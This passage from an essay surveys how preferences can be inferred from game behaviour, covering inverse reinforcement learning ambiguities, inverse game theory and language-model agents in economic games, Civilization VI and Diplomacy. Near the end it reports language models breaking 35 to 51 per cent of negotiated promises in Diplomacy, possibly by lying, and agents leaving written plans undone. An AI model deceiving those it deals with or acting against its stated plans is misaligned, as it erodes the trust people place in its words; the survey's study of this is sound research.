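| 0.66 | −0.37 | 0.26 | 69% |
| 0.77 | −0.61 | 0.20 | 81% |
| 0.88 | −0.42 | 0.30 | 71% |
| 0.99 | −0.44 | 0.28 | 72% |

The counter-terrorists did terribly at 0.55 and fairly well at the other four values. Machado and colleagues report several significant differences among those four, but the margins overlap heavily. One of these differences, a lower score at 0.66 than at 0.88, is the reverse of what the averages show. The only clear effect is the jump between 0.55 and 0.66. We would expect such a jump if players do whichever task has the highest priority, because changing a weight then affects behaviour only when it overtakes another weight.

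The experiment shows that changing this weight changes behaviour when everything else in the program is held fixed, which comparisons between leaders could not show. But inferring the weight from the behaviour would still be difficult. Attempts to defuse the bomb made up the smallest share of actions at a weight of 0.55, as one would expect, but the largest share at 0.66, and the shares at 0.77, 0.88 and 0.99 did not detectably differ. An observer who counted attempts would wrongly conclude that the players at 0.66 cared most about bombs.

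Attacking is an even more misleading indicator. Its share of actions tended to rise with the weight for defusing bombs and was highest when that weight was 0.99, although the weight for attacking never changed. The researchers suggest that players with little interest in the bomb don't rush to the place where the terrorists usually plant it, so they get into fewer fights. Someone looking only at the log could easily mistake a player with a stronger interest in defusing bombs for a more aggressive one.

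### Costs and blind spots

Experiments like these need many matches. Comparing two versions of a player takes roughly $16/d^2$ independent matches per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level. With the invented spreads used earlier, the gap in culture between Hatshepsut and Alexander had a $d$ of about 1.2, which would take 11 matches per version to detect. The gap in cities had a $d$ of 0.17 and would take about 550. Den Teuling's whole dataset has 120 matches. Testing seven weights one at a time would multiply the number of matches needed, and testing combinations of weights would multiply it again.

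The agent may also respond to the change itself. A person who suddenly receives 10,000 gold may wonder what the experimenter is looking for and play accordingly. A trained network may stop working in an unfamiliar situation, and its behaviour would then be weak evidence of its preferences. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted separately how often their CoinRun agents died or got stuck.

A more formal test, on simulated paths through a small grid, compared how probable a path was if the agent was heading for some square with how probable it was if the agent was only reacting to whatever was in front of it. An agent that went efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered after starting in an unfamiliar place had a 7 per cent probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

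Finally, researchers can only test the explanations they have thought of. Amin and Singh's 21 environments identify an agent's rewards for 100 states, but only if those states include everything the agent cares about. Langosco and colleagues tested "go to the wall" because they had noticed that every training level ended at a wall. They acknowledge that other goals might also explain their agents' behaviour. For example, an agent that starts on the left and always goes right may be trying to go right or to get away from where it started, and neither moving the coin nor opening the wall distinguishes these two goals.

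## Separating preferences from mistakes, beliefs and other players' moves

Amin and Singh's experimenter can work out an agent's rewards from 21 environments only because the agent always takes an optimal action. Real players make mistakes and act on beliefs that may be false. A player who leaves a city undefended may not care about losing it, may wrongly think nobody will attack, or may have forgotten about it. A choice depends on what the player wants, what it believes and how well it plans, and behaviour alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

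### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair. One part is a reward function $R$. The other is a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the agent's policy π looks for pairs that satisfy

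$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with some planner. For example, a planner that always produces the observed policy π, whatever the reward function, fits the behaviour perfectly even when the reward is for losing every city.

That planner may look like a trick, but there is a more troubling pair. Suppose a leader builds a temple when it could have built a barracks. It may be a perfect planner that values the temple at 10 and the barracks at 4. It may also be a perfectly bad planner that values them at −10 and −4 and always picks the option it likes least. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

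$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Changing the game doesn't resolve this ambiguity. A second maze can show that an agent likes both x and y, but a perfectly bad planner that hates both squares will take the same route in that maze and in every other. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider this ambiguity worse than the ones Amin and Singh described. If no reward function can be ruled out, anything someone does to help the agent will, under some reward function, fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

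### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour does little to rule out a perfectly bad planner with reversed preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs to the program, so the perfectly bad planner is about as simple as the perfect one.

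Some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are close to the simplest possible. One pairs a planner that always produces the agent's policy π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another pairs a planner that maximises only the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. A program for either pair needs little more than a program for π. No other pair can be much simpler, because any program for a pair becomes a program for π once it applies the planner to the reward function.

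A sensible account of a person is probably more complicated than this, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character long.

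The conjecture may be false for a scripted leader in Civilization IV. The shortest program that plays like Hatshepsut may well be the game's own code together with her weights. The true pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity would still give an observer no reason to prefer it.

### Assuming some rationality, or learning the mistakes

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The exponential rule is one such assumption. It rules out the perfectly bad planner, but it treats every mistake as random.

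Many mistakes are systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. People tend to underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish earlier. The exponential rule gives no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

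The researchers tested whether a program could learn such biases from data. They simulated 12 agents in 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One agent planned optimally, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were copies of these agents that also made random mistakes.

One version of the program first learned how an agent plans from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second version, which had no known rewards, started with a neural network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. The score is the share of the maximum reward that someone would earn by planning optimally for the inferred rewards. The table averages the published scores over each group of six agents.

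| How the program models the agent | No random mistakes | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes the exponential rule | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from optimal planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network instead of an exact calculation loses more than learning the biases gains. This is true of the agents that made no random mistakes, for which learning did no better than assuming optimal planning and the exact calculation did better than any network. For the agents that did make random mistakes, learning from known rewards gave by far the best results, though the exact calculation might also have done well if it had allowed for more randomness.

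A further test supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the second version started without assuming that the agent plans well, its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, but it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves in new mazes, more than any other method. The exact calculation's inferred rewards earned 98 per cent of the maximum, but it predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. Predictive accuracy, which was the main check on the World of Warcraft weights, can therefore be a poor guide to whether inferred preferences are right.

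A researcher could ask people to play some matches purely for culture, learn how they misplay when their goal is known, and then let them play as they like. This works only if people plan the same way in both kinds of match. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

A bias can even make an agent's preferences easier to infer, if the observer understands the bias. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent near a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from its move which one it prefers. An overly optimistic agent risks falling in and heads for the larger reward.

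### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), and almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. Even a tiny error in the observer's assumption about the player's discount factor can leave the inferred reward function about that far from the true one.

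Suppose a player can attack a city now, which is worth 0 points, or train troops for a turn and attack on the next. One player gets 1 point from training and nothing from the later attack. Another dislikes training so much that it is worth −899 points, but gets 1,000 points from the later attack. With a discount factor of 0.9, training first is worth 1 point to the first player and −899 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1 point to the second, so both train.

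If the observer thinks the discount factor is 0.89, training first will seem to be worth −899 + 890 = −9 points to the second player. The observer will reject that player's real preferences, because at 0.89 someone who held them would attack at once. At that discount factor, the two players' reward functions rank the options in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. But the players behave identically, so the observer will infer the same reward function for both, and it must be at least 0.5 away from at least one of their real ones.

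The same limit applies when the observer is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose one agent gets 1 point for each of these moves, while another loses 1 point for moving straight right and gets 2 for either diagonal. Trying to go right is worth an average of 1 point to both. An observer who doesn't know the floor is slippery will think that trying to go right always moves an agent straight right. If that were true, the first agent would want to go right and the second would want to avoid it.

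Small errors in measuring behaviour can also be serious. Suppose one player values a temple 0.1 points more than a barracks and another values it 0.1 points less. Under the exponential rule with α = 0.1, the first chooses the temple 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent. An observer would need about 100,000 choices to tell which player was which with 95 per cent accuracy.

Few players are so indifferent, and Skalse and Abate agree that this case alone isn't very worrying. But excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because large numbers can cancel out, as the miser's did, and leave only a tiny difference between the player's options.

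Getting α wrong is harmless if the observer knows the whole policy. Doubling α changes behaviour in the same way as doubling every reward, so the observer will misjudge the scale of the rewards but still rank them correctly.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct a case in which a tiny error in the model leads to a huge error in the reward. To do so, they have to make the person behave oddly at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the average error has a limit:

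$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers defining the true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred list. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the model's prediction $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person meets, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

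They also limit the effect of a wrong discount factor on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, but the limit can be loose. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, and a true discount factor of 0.9 mistaken for 0.89, the limit is about 5.5. For comparison, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is only about 1.1 between a player who always takes the same one of three actions and a model that assigns the three actions equal probability.

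Their experiments are more encouraging than this figure. In simulated mazes and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved their model from near-optimal play towards a copy of the people's play, the inferred reward steadily improved. But each change moved the model directly towards how the people actually played, and a researcher guessing at people's biases could easily change it in the wrong direction.

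The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different ranges of possible preferences. In each of Hong and colleagues' tests, only one number was unknown, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function in their worst cases, but acknowledge that a narrower range might avoid some of them. They also object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be small for two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders.

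An observer of Civilization IV could consider only the seven preferences in the leader file and the few values each is permitted to take. This would rule out the possibility that a player gets 1,000 points for a well-prepared attack, but also any preference missing from the list.

### An army built from ambition or fear

In a game with opponents, an observer also has to know what the player expects those opponents to do. Skalse and Abate leave games with several agents to future work, but a player who expects an opponent to follow a fixed policy can treat that opponent as part of the environment. An observer who is wrong about this expectation then misjudges the environment the player is planning for, as does one who doesn't know that the floor is slippery.

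Suppose a player must build either an army or a temple while a neighbour decides whether to attack. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to the player. An army is worth $a$ when the neighbour stays peaceful, and most of that value comes from using it for conquest.

| | Neighbour attacks | Neighbour stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Build an army | 0 | $a$ |
| Build a temple | −30 | 10 |

If the player thinks that the neighbour will attack with probability $q$, the army is worth more than the temple by

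$$D = (1-q)\,a + 40q - 10$$

An ambitious player who values conquest at 20 and expects no attack has a $D$ of 20 − 10 = 10. A fearful player who has no interest in conquest and expects an attack half the time has a $D$ of 20 − 10 = 10 as well. With α at 0.1, both build the army about 73 per cent of the time. Many other combinations give the same result:

| Expected chance of attack | Value of an army in peacetime | Advantage of the army |
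|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | −10 | 10 |

The player in the last row would much rather not have an army, but builds one as often as the ambitious player. Observing the same situation a thousand times would not show which row describes the player. An observer who measured aggression by army size would give all four players the same score.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. Her call fits either of these opposite aims, depending on what she believes about Bob's hand.

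Someone who could read the program behind Alice's decision might tell which aim she had, provided the names in the program meant what they seemed to mean. Otherwise, it would help to see what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. The equivalent in the army game is to make attacks by the neighbour impossible and tell the player so. The ambitious player would still build an army 73 per cent of the time, but the fearful player only 27 per cent.

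### Can choices in a game reveal preferences?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that choices in games can't reveal preferences without assumptions about beliefs. Samuelson's shopper gets the basket they choose, but a player who builds an army isn't choosing between war and peace, because the outcome also depends on what the neighbour does. The choice shows that the player preferred building an army to building a temple, given what the player expected, but not how the player ranks the four outcomes.

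A defender of revealed preference could reply that choices can reveal beliefs too. We could offer the player a bet that pays 10 gold if the neighbour attacks. If the player will pay up to 5 gold for it, the player presumably thinks the chance of an attack is 50 per cent. But this inference assumes that gold is equally useful whether or not there is an attack. A player who would need the gold to rebuild after an attack might pay 5 for the bet even if the chance were only 30 per cent, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

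Another reply is to define a preference as a disposition to choose, without reference to beliefs. The ambitious player and the fearful player then have the same preference, since both tend to build armies in this situation. This definition is consistent, but it doesn't help predict what each will do if the neighbour disarms. Armstrong and Mindermann think revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but object to taking it too far, because a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

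### Inferring payoffs from an equilibrium

Inverse game theory deals with beliefs by assuming that the players are in equilibrium, then working out which payoffs would make their behaviour an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as possible against what the others actually do, so the observer can use the others' recorded behaviour in place of the player's unknown beliefs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites Waugh and colleagues (2011) and Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) as examples of this approach.

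Suppose the opponent makes move $j$ with probability $q_j$, and $u_{ij}$ is what the player gets from action $i$ when the opponent makes that move. For every action $i$ that the player uses and every alternative $k$, equilibrium requires

$$\sum_j q_j\,(u_{ij} - u_{kj}) \ge 0$$

If the player sometimes builds an army and sometimes a temple, neither can be better than the other, so $D$ must be zero. If the neighbour attacks in 10 per cent of matches, then 0.9$a$ + 4 − 10 = 0 and $a$ is about 6.7. The exact share of matches in which the player builds an army gives information about the neighbour's payoffs rather than about $a$, because a neighbour who attacks in only some matches must also be indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

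This gives a single answer only because the other three payoffs in the table are known. If all four were unknown, the observer would have one equation for four numbers. Besides the usual ambiguities of constant and rescaled rewards, the observer could add any amount to both of the player's payoffs in the column where the neighbour attacks without changing which action is best, since the player can't choose the column. If the player always builds an army and the neighbour never attacks, the condition implies only that $a$ is at least 10.

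The answer can be badly wrong when the players aren't in equilibrium. Suppose the player builds an army in 73 per cent of matches and the neighbour attacks in 10 per cent. The inferred value of $a$ depends heavily on what the observer assumes:

| Assumption about the player | Inferred value of an army in peacetime |
|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes and knows the true chance of attack | 6.7 |
| Follows the exponential rule with α = 0.1 and knows the true chance | 17.8 |
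| Follows the exponential rule with α = 0.1 and expects an attack half the time | 0 |

Recent work tries to estimate some of these assumptions instead of fixing them in advance. Abels and colleagues fit preferences and imperfect planning together. They report that Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models' choices in simple games to infer what the models assumed about their opponents' reasoning.

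The inferred payoffs also depend on the order of moves. So far, the neighbour has decided whether to attack without knowing what the player would build. Suppose instead that the neighbour sees the player's choice first, attacks anyone who builds a temple and leaves anyone with an army alone. The player now gets $a$ from the army and −30 from the temple, so always building an army is best for any $a$ above −30. A player who dislikes armies may still build one in every match to deter the neighbour. The log would show a large army and no attacks, and an observer who assumed simultaneous moves would conclude that the player values the army at 10 or more.

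## Language-model agents in strategic games

A language model is a neural network trained on text, and it plays a game by reading a description of the position and writing its move. It has no leader file to check an inference against, but researchers can tell it what to care about in its prompt, the text it reads before it plays, and can ask it to write down its plans. They can then compare the preferences they infer from its play with those instructions or plans. Both are weaker evidence than Hatshepsut's file, because a model may not follow an instruction or carry out a plan.

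Abels and colleagues used such instructions to test their Preference-Behavior Model, which estimates both what an agent wants and how imperfectly it makes decisions. They gave each language model a scripted partner and disclosed the script in the prompt, which avoided much of the uncertainty about the language model's beliefs.

### Three games with instructed preferences

The researchers tested three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games of one to five rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 tokens and choose a whole number from 0 to 10 at the same time.

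In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor, but more than one to the contributor and partner combined. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock. Too much total effort lowers the return on every unit of effort, and the stock can collapse. The prompt for each game also reports an environmental outcome, which never affects anyone's earnings.

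The model assumes that an agent values the outcome of a game as

$$U = \frac{w_{\text{pay}}\,\big((1-k)X + kY\big) - w_{\text{gap}}\,|X-Y| + w_{\text{env}}\,E}{10}$$

Here $X$ is the agent's own total payoff, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the environmental outcome. The material weight $w_{\text{pay}}$ is how much the agent cares about payoffs, and the altruism share $k$ is the fraction of that weight given to the partner's payoff. The inequality weight $w_{\text{gap}}$ is positive if the agent dislikes inequality and negative if it likes it. The values of $w_{\text{pay}}$, $w_{\text{env}}$ and $|w_{\text{gap}}|$ add up to 1.

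Suppose one round is left, and a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor, gives the partner 0.8, and raises or lowers the environmental outcome by 0.6. The table shows what contributing one token is worth to three agents, before dividing by 10.

| Agent cares about | Contributions help the environment | Contributions harm the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both payoffs equally | 0.2 | 0.2 |
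| Own payoff and the environment equally | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The altruist and the environmentalist both contribute when contributions help the environment, but only the altruist contributes when they harm it. Abels and colleagues included both kinds of scenario to tell these motives apart. They also varied the returns, the length of the game, the players' starting wealth and the partner's script.

### Five ways to depart from perfect play

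The choice rule has five parameters besides the preferences. If $q_{\text{full}}$ is the value of an action to an agent that plans to the end of the game and $q_{\text{one}}$ is its value for the current round alone, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{\epsilon}{11} + (1-\epsilon)\big[\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a) + (1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)\big]$$

where, with $h$ standing for either "full" or "one",

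$$p_h(a) = \frac{e^{\beta q_h(a) + bR_a}}{\sum_{c} e^{\beta q_h(c) + bR_c}}$$

Precision, β, plays the same role as α in Ramachandran and Amir's exponential rule, making better actions more likely. The discount factor, δ, enters through $q_{\text{full}}$. The parameter ω is the probability that the agent considers only the current round. $R_a$ is 1 for the action the agent chose last time and 0 for any other, so an agent with a positive $b$ tends to repeat its last action. The parameter ε is the probability that the agent picks one of the 11 numbers at random.

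These parameters matter because the same contribution can have several causes. Suppose the partner copies the agent's previous contribution, the returns are 0.6 and 0.8 again, and two rounds remain. A self-interested agent loses 0.4 on each token it contributes now and gets back 0.8 in the next round. If it plans ahead and its discount factor is above 0.5, it contributes now and gives nothing in the last round. A self-interested agent that considers only the current round gives nothing in either. An agent that cares equally about both payoffs contributes in both. Contributing in the first of these rounds is therefore weak evidence of altruism, and not contributing may only mean that the agent doesn't plan ahead.

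Abels and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate the preferences and the five parameters together. Their starting assumptions favour nearly optimal play, so the estimates include mistakes only if mistakes help explain the choices. The rule also requires β to be zero or more, which excludes by assumption the perfectly bad planner with reversed preferences.

### How well the choices matched the instructions

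The researchers wrote 24 preference profiles in ordinary language, such as instructions for the language model to care only about its own payoff or to balance equality against the environment. One profile was an instruction to care about none of the four outcomes, so it has no numerical target. For the other 23, the researchers could compare the inferred weights with the intended ones. They also included a control condition without preference instructions. They ran about 1,400 games for every combination of model, profile and game.

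The correlation between intended and inferred weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. Even with correlations this high, the errors in particular weights can be large. The table gives average estimates from the games and from a separate set of questionnaire-style tasks.

| Preference | Intended | Inferred from games | Inferred from questionnaires |
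|---|---|---|---|
| Material weight | 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| Material weight | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| Material weight | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| Material weight | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Altruism share | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Altruism share | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Inequality weight | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| Inequality weight | −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| Inequality weight | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |

The games recovered the extreme weights well but hardly distinguished between intended material weights of a third and a half. This may be partly because the instructions were in words. Asking someone to balance their own interests against the environment doesn't specify a ratio of 50 to 50, so the intended number is the researchers' interpretation, as it was for den Teuling's human players.

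The results also depended on the game. Language models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. The lower weight may mean that the models followed the instruction less closely in that game, or that the formula describes their choices there badly.

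To test whether such gaps were just estimation errors, Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at their intended values and estimated only the five behavioural parameters. This version predicted new choices worse than the full model in all three games, which suggests that the language models departed from their instructions systematically. Predictions were also worse when they estimated the preferences but assumed almost perfect planning.

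### Cooperation without altruism

A single indicator can also mislead badly in these games. Suppose that in the collective-risk dilemma each player starts with 10 tokens, the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 5, and falling short carries a 90 per cent risk of losing three-quarters of the tokens each player kept. An agent that contributes nothing ends the round with 3.25 tokens on average, and one that contributes 5 keeps 5. A purely self-interested agent therefore contributes, which also raises the partner's average earnings from about 1.6 to 5.

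In general, if $d$ is the amount missing, $r$ the risk of a loss and $\ell$ the share lost, it pays a self-interested agent to cover the gap when

$$d < 10\,r\,\ell$$

A healthy shared stock is just as ambiguous. In one version of the common-pool dilemma, if the partner's effort is 4, an agent that puts in effort $x$ earns $10 + 0.1x(8-x)$ tokens. It earns the most, 11.6 tokens, at an effort of 4, and only 8 at the maximum effort of 10. A self-interested agent therefore leaves much of the stock alone, even though it does not care about conservation.

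The results from the control condition fit this explanation. Without preference instructions, all three language models had an altruism share close to zero in every game. Yet partners earned more in the collective-risk and common-pool dilemmas than in the public goods game, where Muse and Qwen left them with little. An observer who measured altruism by the partner's payoff would call the same models considerate in two games and selfish in the third.

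Cooperation can also depend on what an agent believes about the other player. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. A model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself if it had reason to think that the stranger's choices would match its own, although some decisions looked as if models favoured their copies. Even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate when both players will make the same choice, because cooperating then leads to mutual cooperation.

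### Questionnaires and other games

The models chose more generously in the questionnaire-style tasks than in the games. Abels and colleagues used 15 sets of choices, in which a model could divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient or give some to an environmental cause. Without preference instructions, all three models gave about as much weight to the recipient's payoff as to their own, and much more weight to the environment than in the games.

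Even in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the researchers predicted from the questionnaire estimates, so poor planning doesn't explain the difference. But the questionnaires and the games may measure concern for different things. A passive recipient in the questionnaires depends entirely on the model's decision, while a partner in a game has tokens and choices of its own. The environmental outcome was sometimes a donation to a non-profit organisation in the questionnaires and an abstract number in the games.

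The researchers estimated preferences and behavioural parameters in one game and used them, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than those that assumed the language model followed its instructions perfectly. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for the other two games.

This result is better than the one the Civilization IV classifiers achieved on new leaders, but the test was different because the game was new and the agent was familiar. Some of the success may come from habits, such as repeating the previous choice, because the researchers transferred the parameters for habits along with those for preferences.

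Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making together doesn't guarantee a unique split between them. The overall scale of the weights comes from the rule that they add up to 1, not from the choices. The formula also omits any motive beyond payoffs, inequality and the environment. The games were short, each instruction had only one wording, and no partner was unknown or adaptive. With an unknown partner, a wrong assumption about the model's expectations could distort the estimate of its preferences.

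### Twenty-three games of Civilization VI

Full strategy games have none of these controls. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had language models play Civilization VI, a later game in the series, against its built-in computer players. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight games each, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi-K2.5 played one. The models won three of these 23 games. A game could last more than 300 turns and cost about $31 to $229.

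The researchers asked which of 13 quantities best distinguished the models. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between models rather than between games played by the same model:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the models' true averages and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between games played by the same model. A value of 1 means each model gets the same result in every game, but the models differ from one another. A value of 0 means knowing which model played doesn't help to predict the result. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the models' averages are closer together than chance alone would usually make them.

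The estimates cover the 19 games on the main map.

| Quantity | ICC | Standard deviation within a model | Standard deviation of the four averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration at turn 100 | 0.717 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Exploration at turn 50 | 0.458 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Final science | 0.039 | 47.1 | 38.8 |
| Final culture | 0.029 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Final gold | −0.078 | 2,948 | 1,532 |
| Cities at turn 100 | −0.124 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
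| Final number of cities | −0.170 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Gold was as unhelpful here as in Civilization IV. The standard deviation between the models' averages was 1,532, but luck would typically produce about 1,800 even if the models were identical, because three of the averages come from six games and the fourth from a single game. For exploration at turn 100, the standard deviation was 5.5, compared with about 2.2 expected from luck.

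Even the result for exploration is tentative. Its p-value is 0.0065, but that is the lowest among 13 quantities, and multiplying by 13 to correct for this gives 0.08. Andrews and colleagues describe their data as a pilot and don't rank the models.

A high intraclass correlation would also show only that an indicator identifies the model, as den Teuling's data could often identify the leader, and not that one model likes exploring more than another. All the models received the same playbook, which recommended automated scouts and exploring at least half of the land by turn 100. A model that explored more may have followed this advice more closely. The playbook also recommended having four or five cities by turn 100, which may be one reason why the number of cities distinguished the models so poorly. It advised spending any gold above 500 unless the player had a particular purchase in mind,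 so a model with a large treasury could have been saving for something or ignoring the advice.

Models also missed things that a person would see on the screen, because they received information only when they requested it. Under the playbook, they were supposed to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of the 20 defeats, the model never checked during the last 20 turns, although a rival's approaching victory would have been visible. An observer might conclude that such a model didn't mind losing, when it may not have known that it was about to lose. A log of a model's requests is more useful here than a log of its gold and cities, because it shows what the model had looked at before it acted.

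*Vox Deorum* (2025) reports that language models played Civilization V competitively and in distinct styles across 2,327 complete games. But the models chose only the broad strategy, and other software made the detailed moves. The number of temples in such a game therefore depends on both the language model and that software.

Consistent styles appear in other games too. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that models in simulated nuclear crises showed "personalities" strikingly similar to those of earlier models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort play in repeated games into known strategies, such as always cooperating or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. They call these strategies behavioural intentions, but define an intention as a rule for choosing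 the next move based on past moves. Such a rule is a policy, and different preferences can lead to the same policy. An agent could play tit-for-tat because it values fairness or because it expects to earn more that way.

### Plans and promises

A written plan might reveal the purpose behind an action. If a model writes that it is saving gold for a university, that is a reason to think it doesn't want gold for its own sake. The playbook for the Civilization VI agents included an instruction to keep a diary with concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, so Andrews and colleagues could check whether the agents carried out those plans.

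Researchers scored 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 games, giving each 1 if the agent carried it out within ten turns and half if it did so partly. Claude scored 48.2 per cent, GPT-5.4 63.2 per cent and Gemini 65.8 per cent. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall score only from 57.7 to 63.4 per cent, and agents still left 27.5 per cent of their commitments entirely undone.

The numbers are rough because Andrews and colleagues didn't choose the diary entries at random and another language model did the labelling, though it agreed with a human on 92 of 100 commitments. An agent may also have dropped a plan for a good reason, such as an attack by a neighbour. Even so, an observer who relied on the diaries would often be wrong about what an agent would do next. A stated plan is a second imperfect indicator, most useful when it agrees with later actions that the agent would have had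 little reason to take without that plan.

Promises to other players have the additional problem that the agent may be lying. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, studied language models in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and then move their armies and fleets at the same time. They used one language model to find promises in the negotiations and another to judge whether the player kept them. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi-K2.

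Some broken promises may be failures of skill rather than betrayals. Models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral. A player can usually stay neutral just by leaving someone alone, whereas support requires a correctly written order, which models often got wrong.

### Peaceful or unskilled

Skill also affects how aggressive a model looks. In Diplomacy, a unit can move, support another unit or hold its position. Mistral-Small, one of the weaker models, gave hold orders 58.9 per cent of the time with the original prompt. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference for peace.

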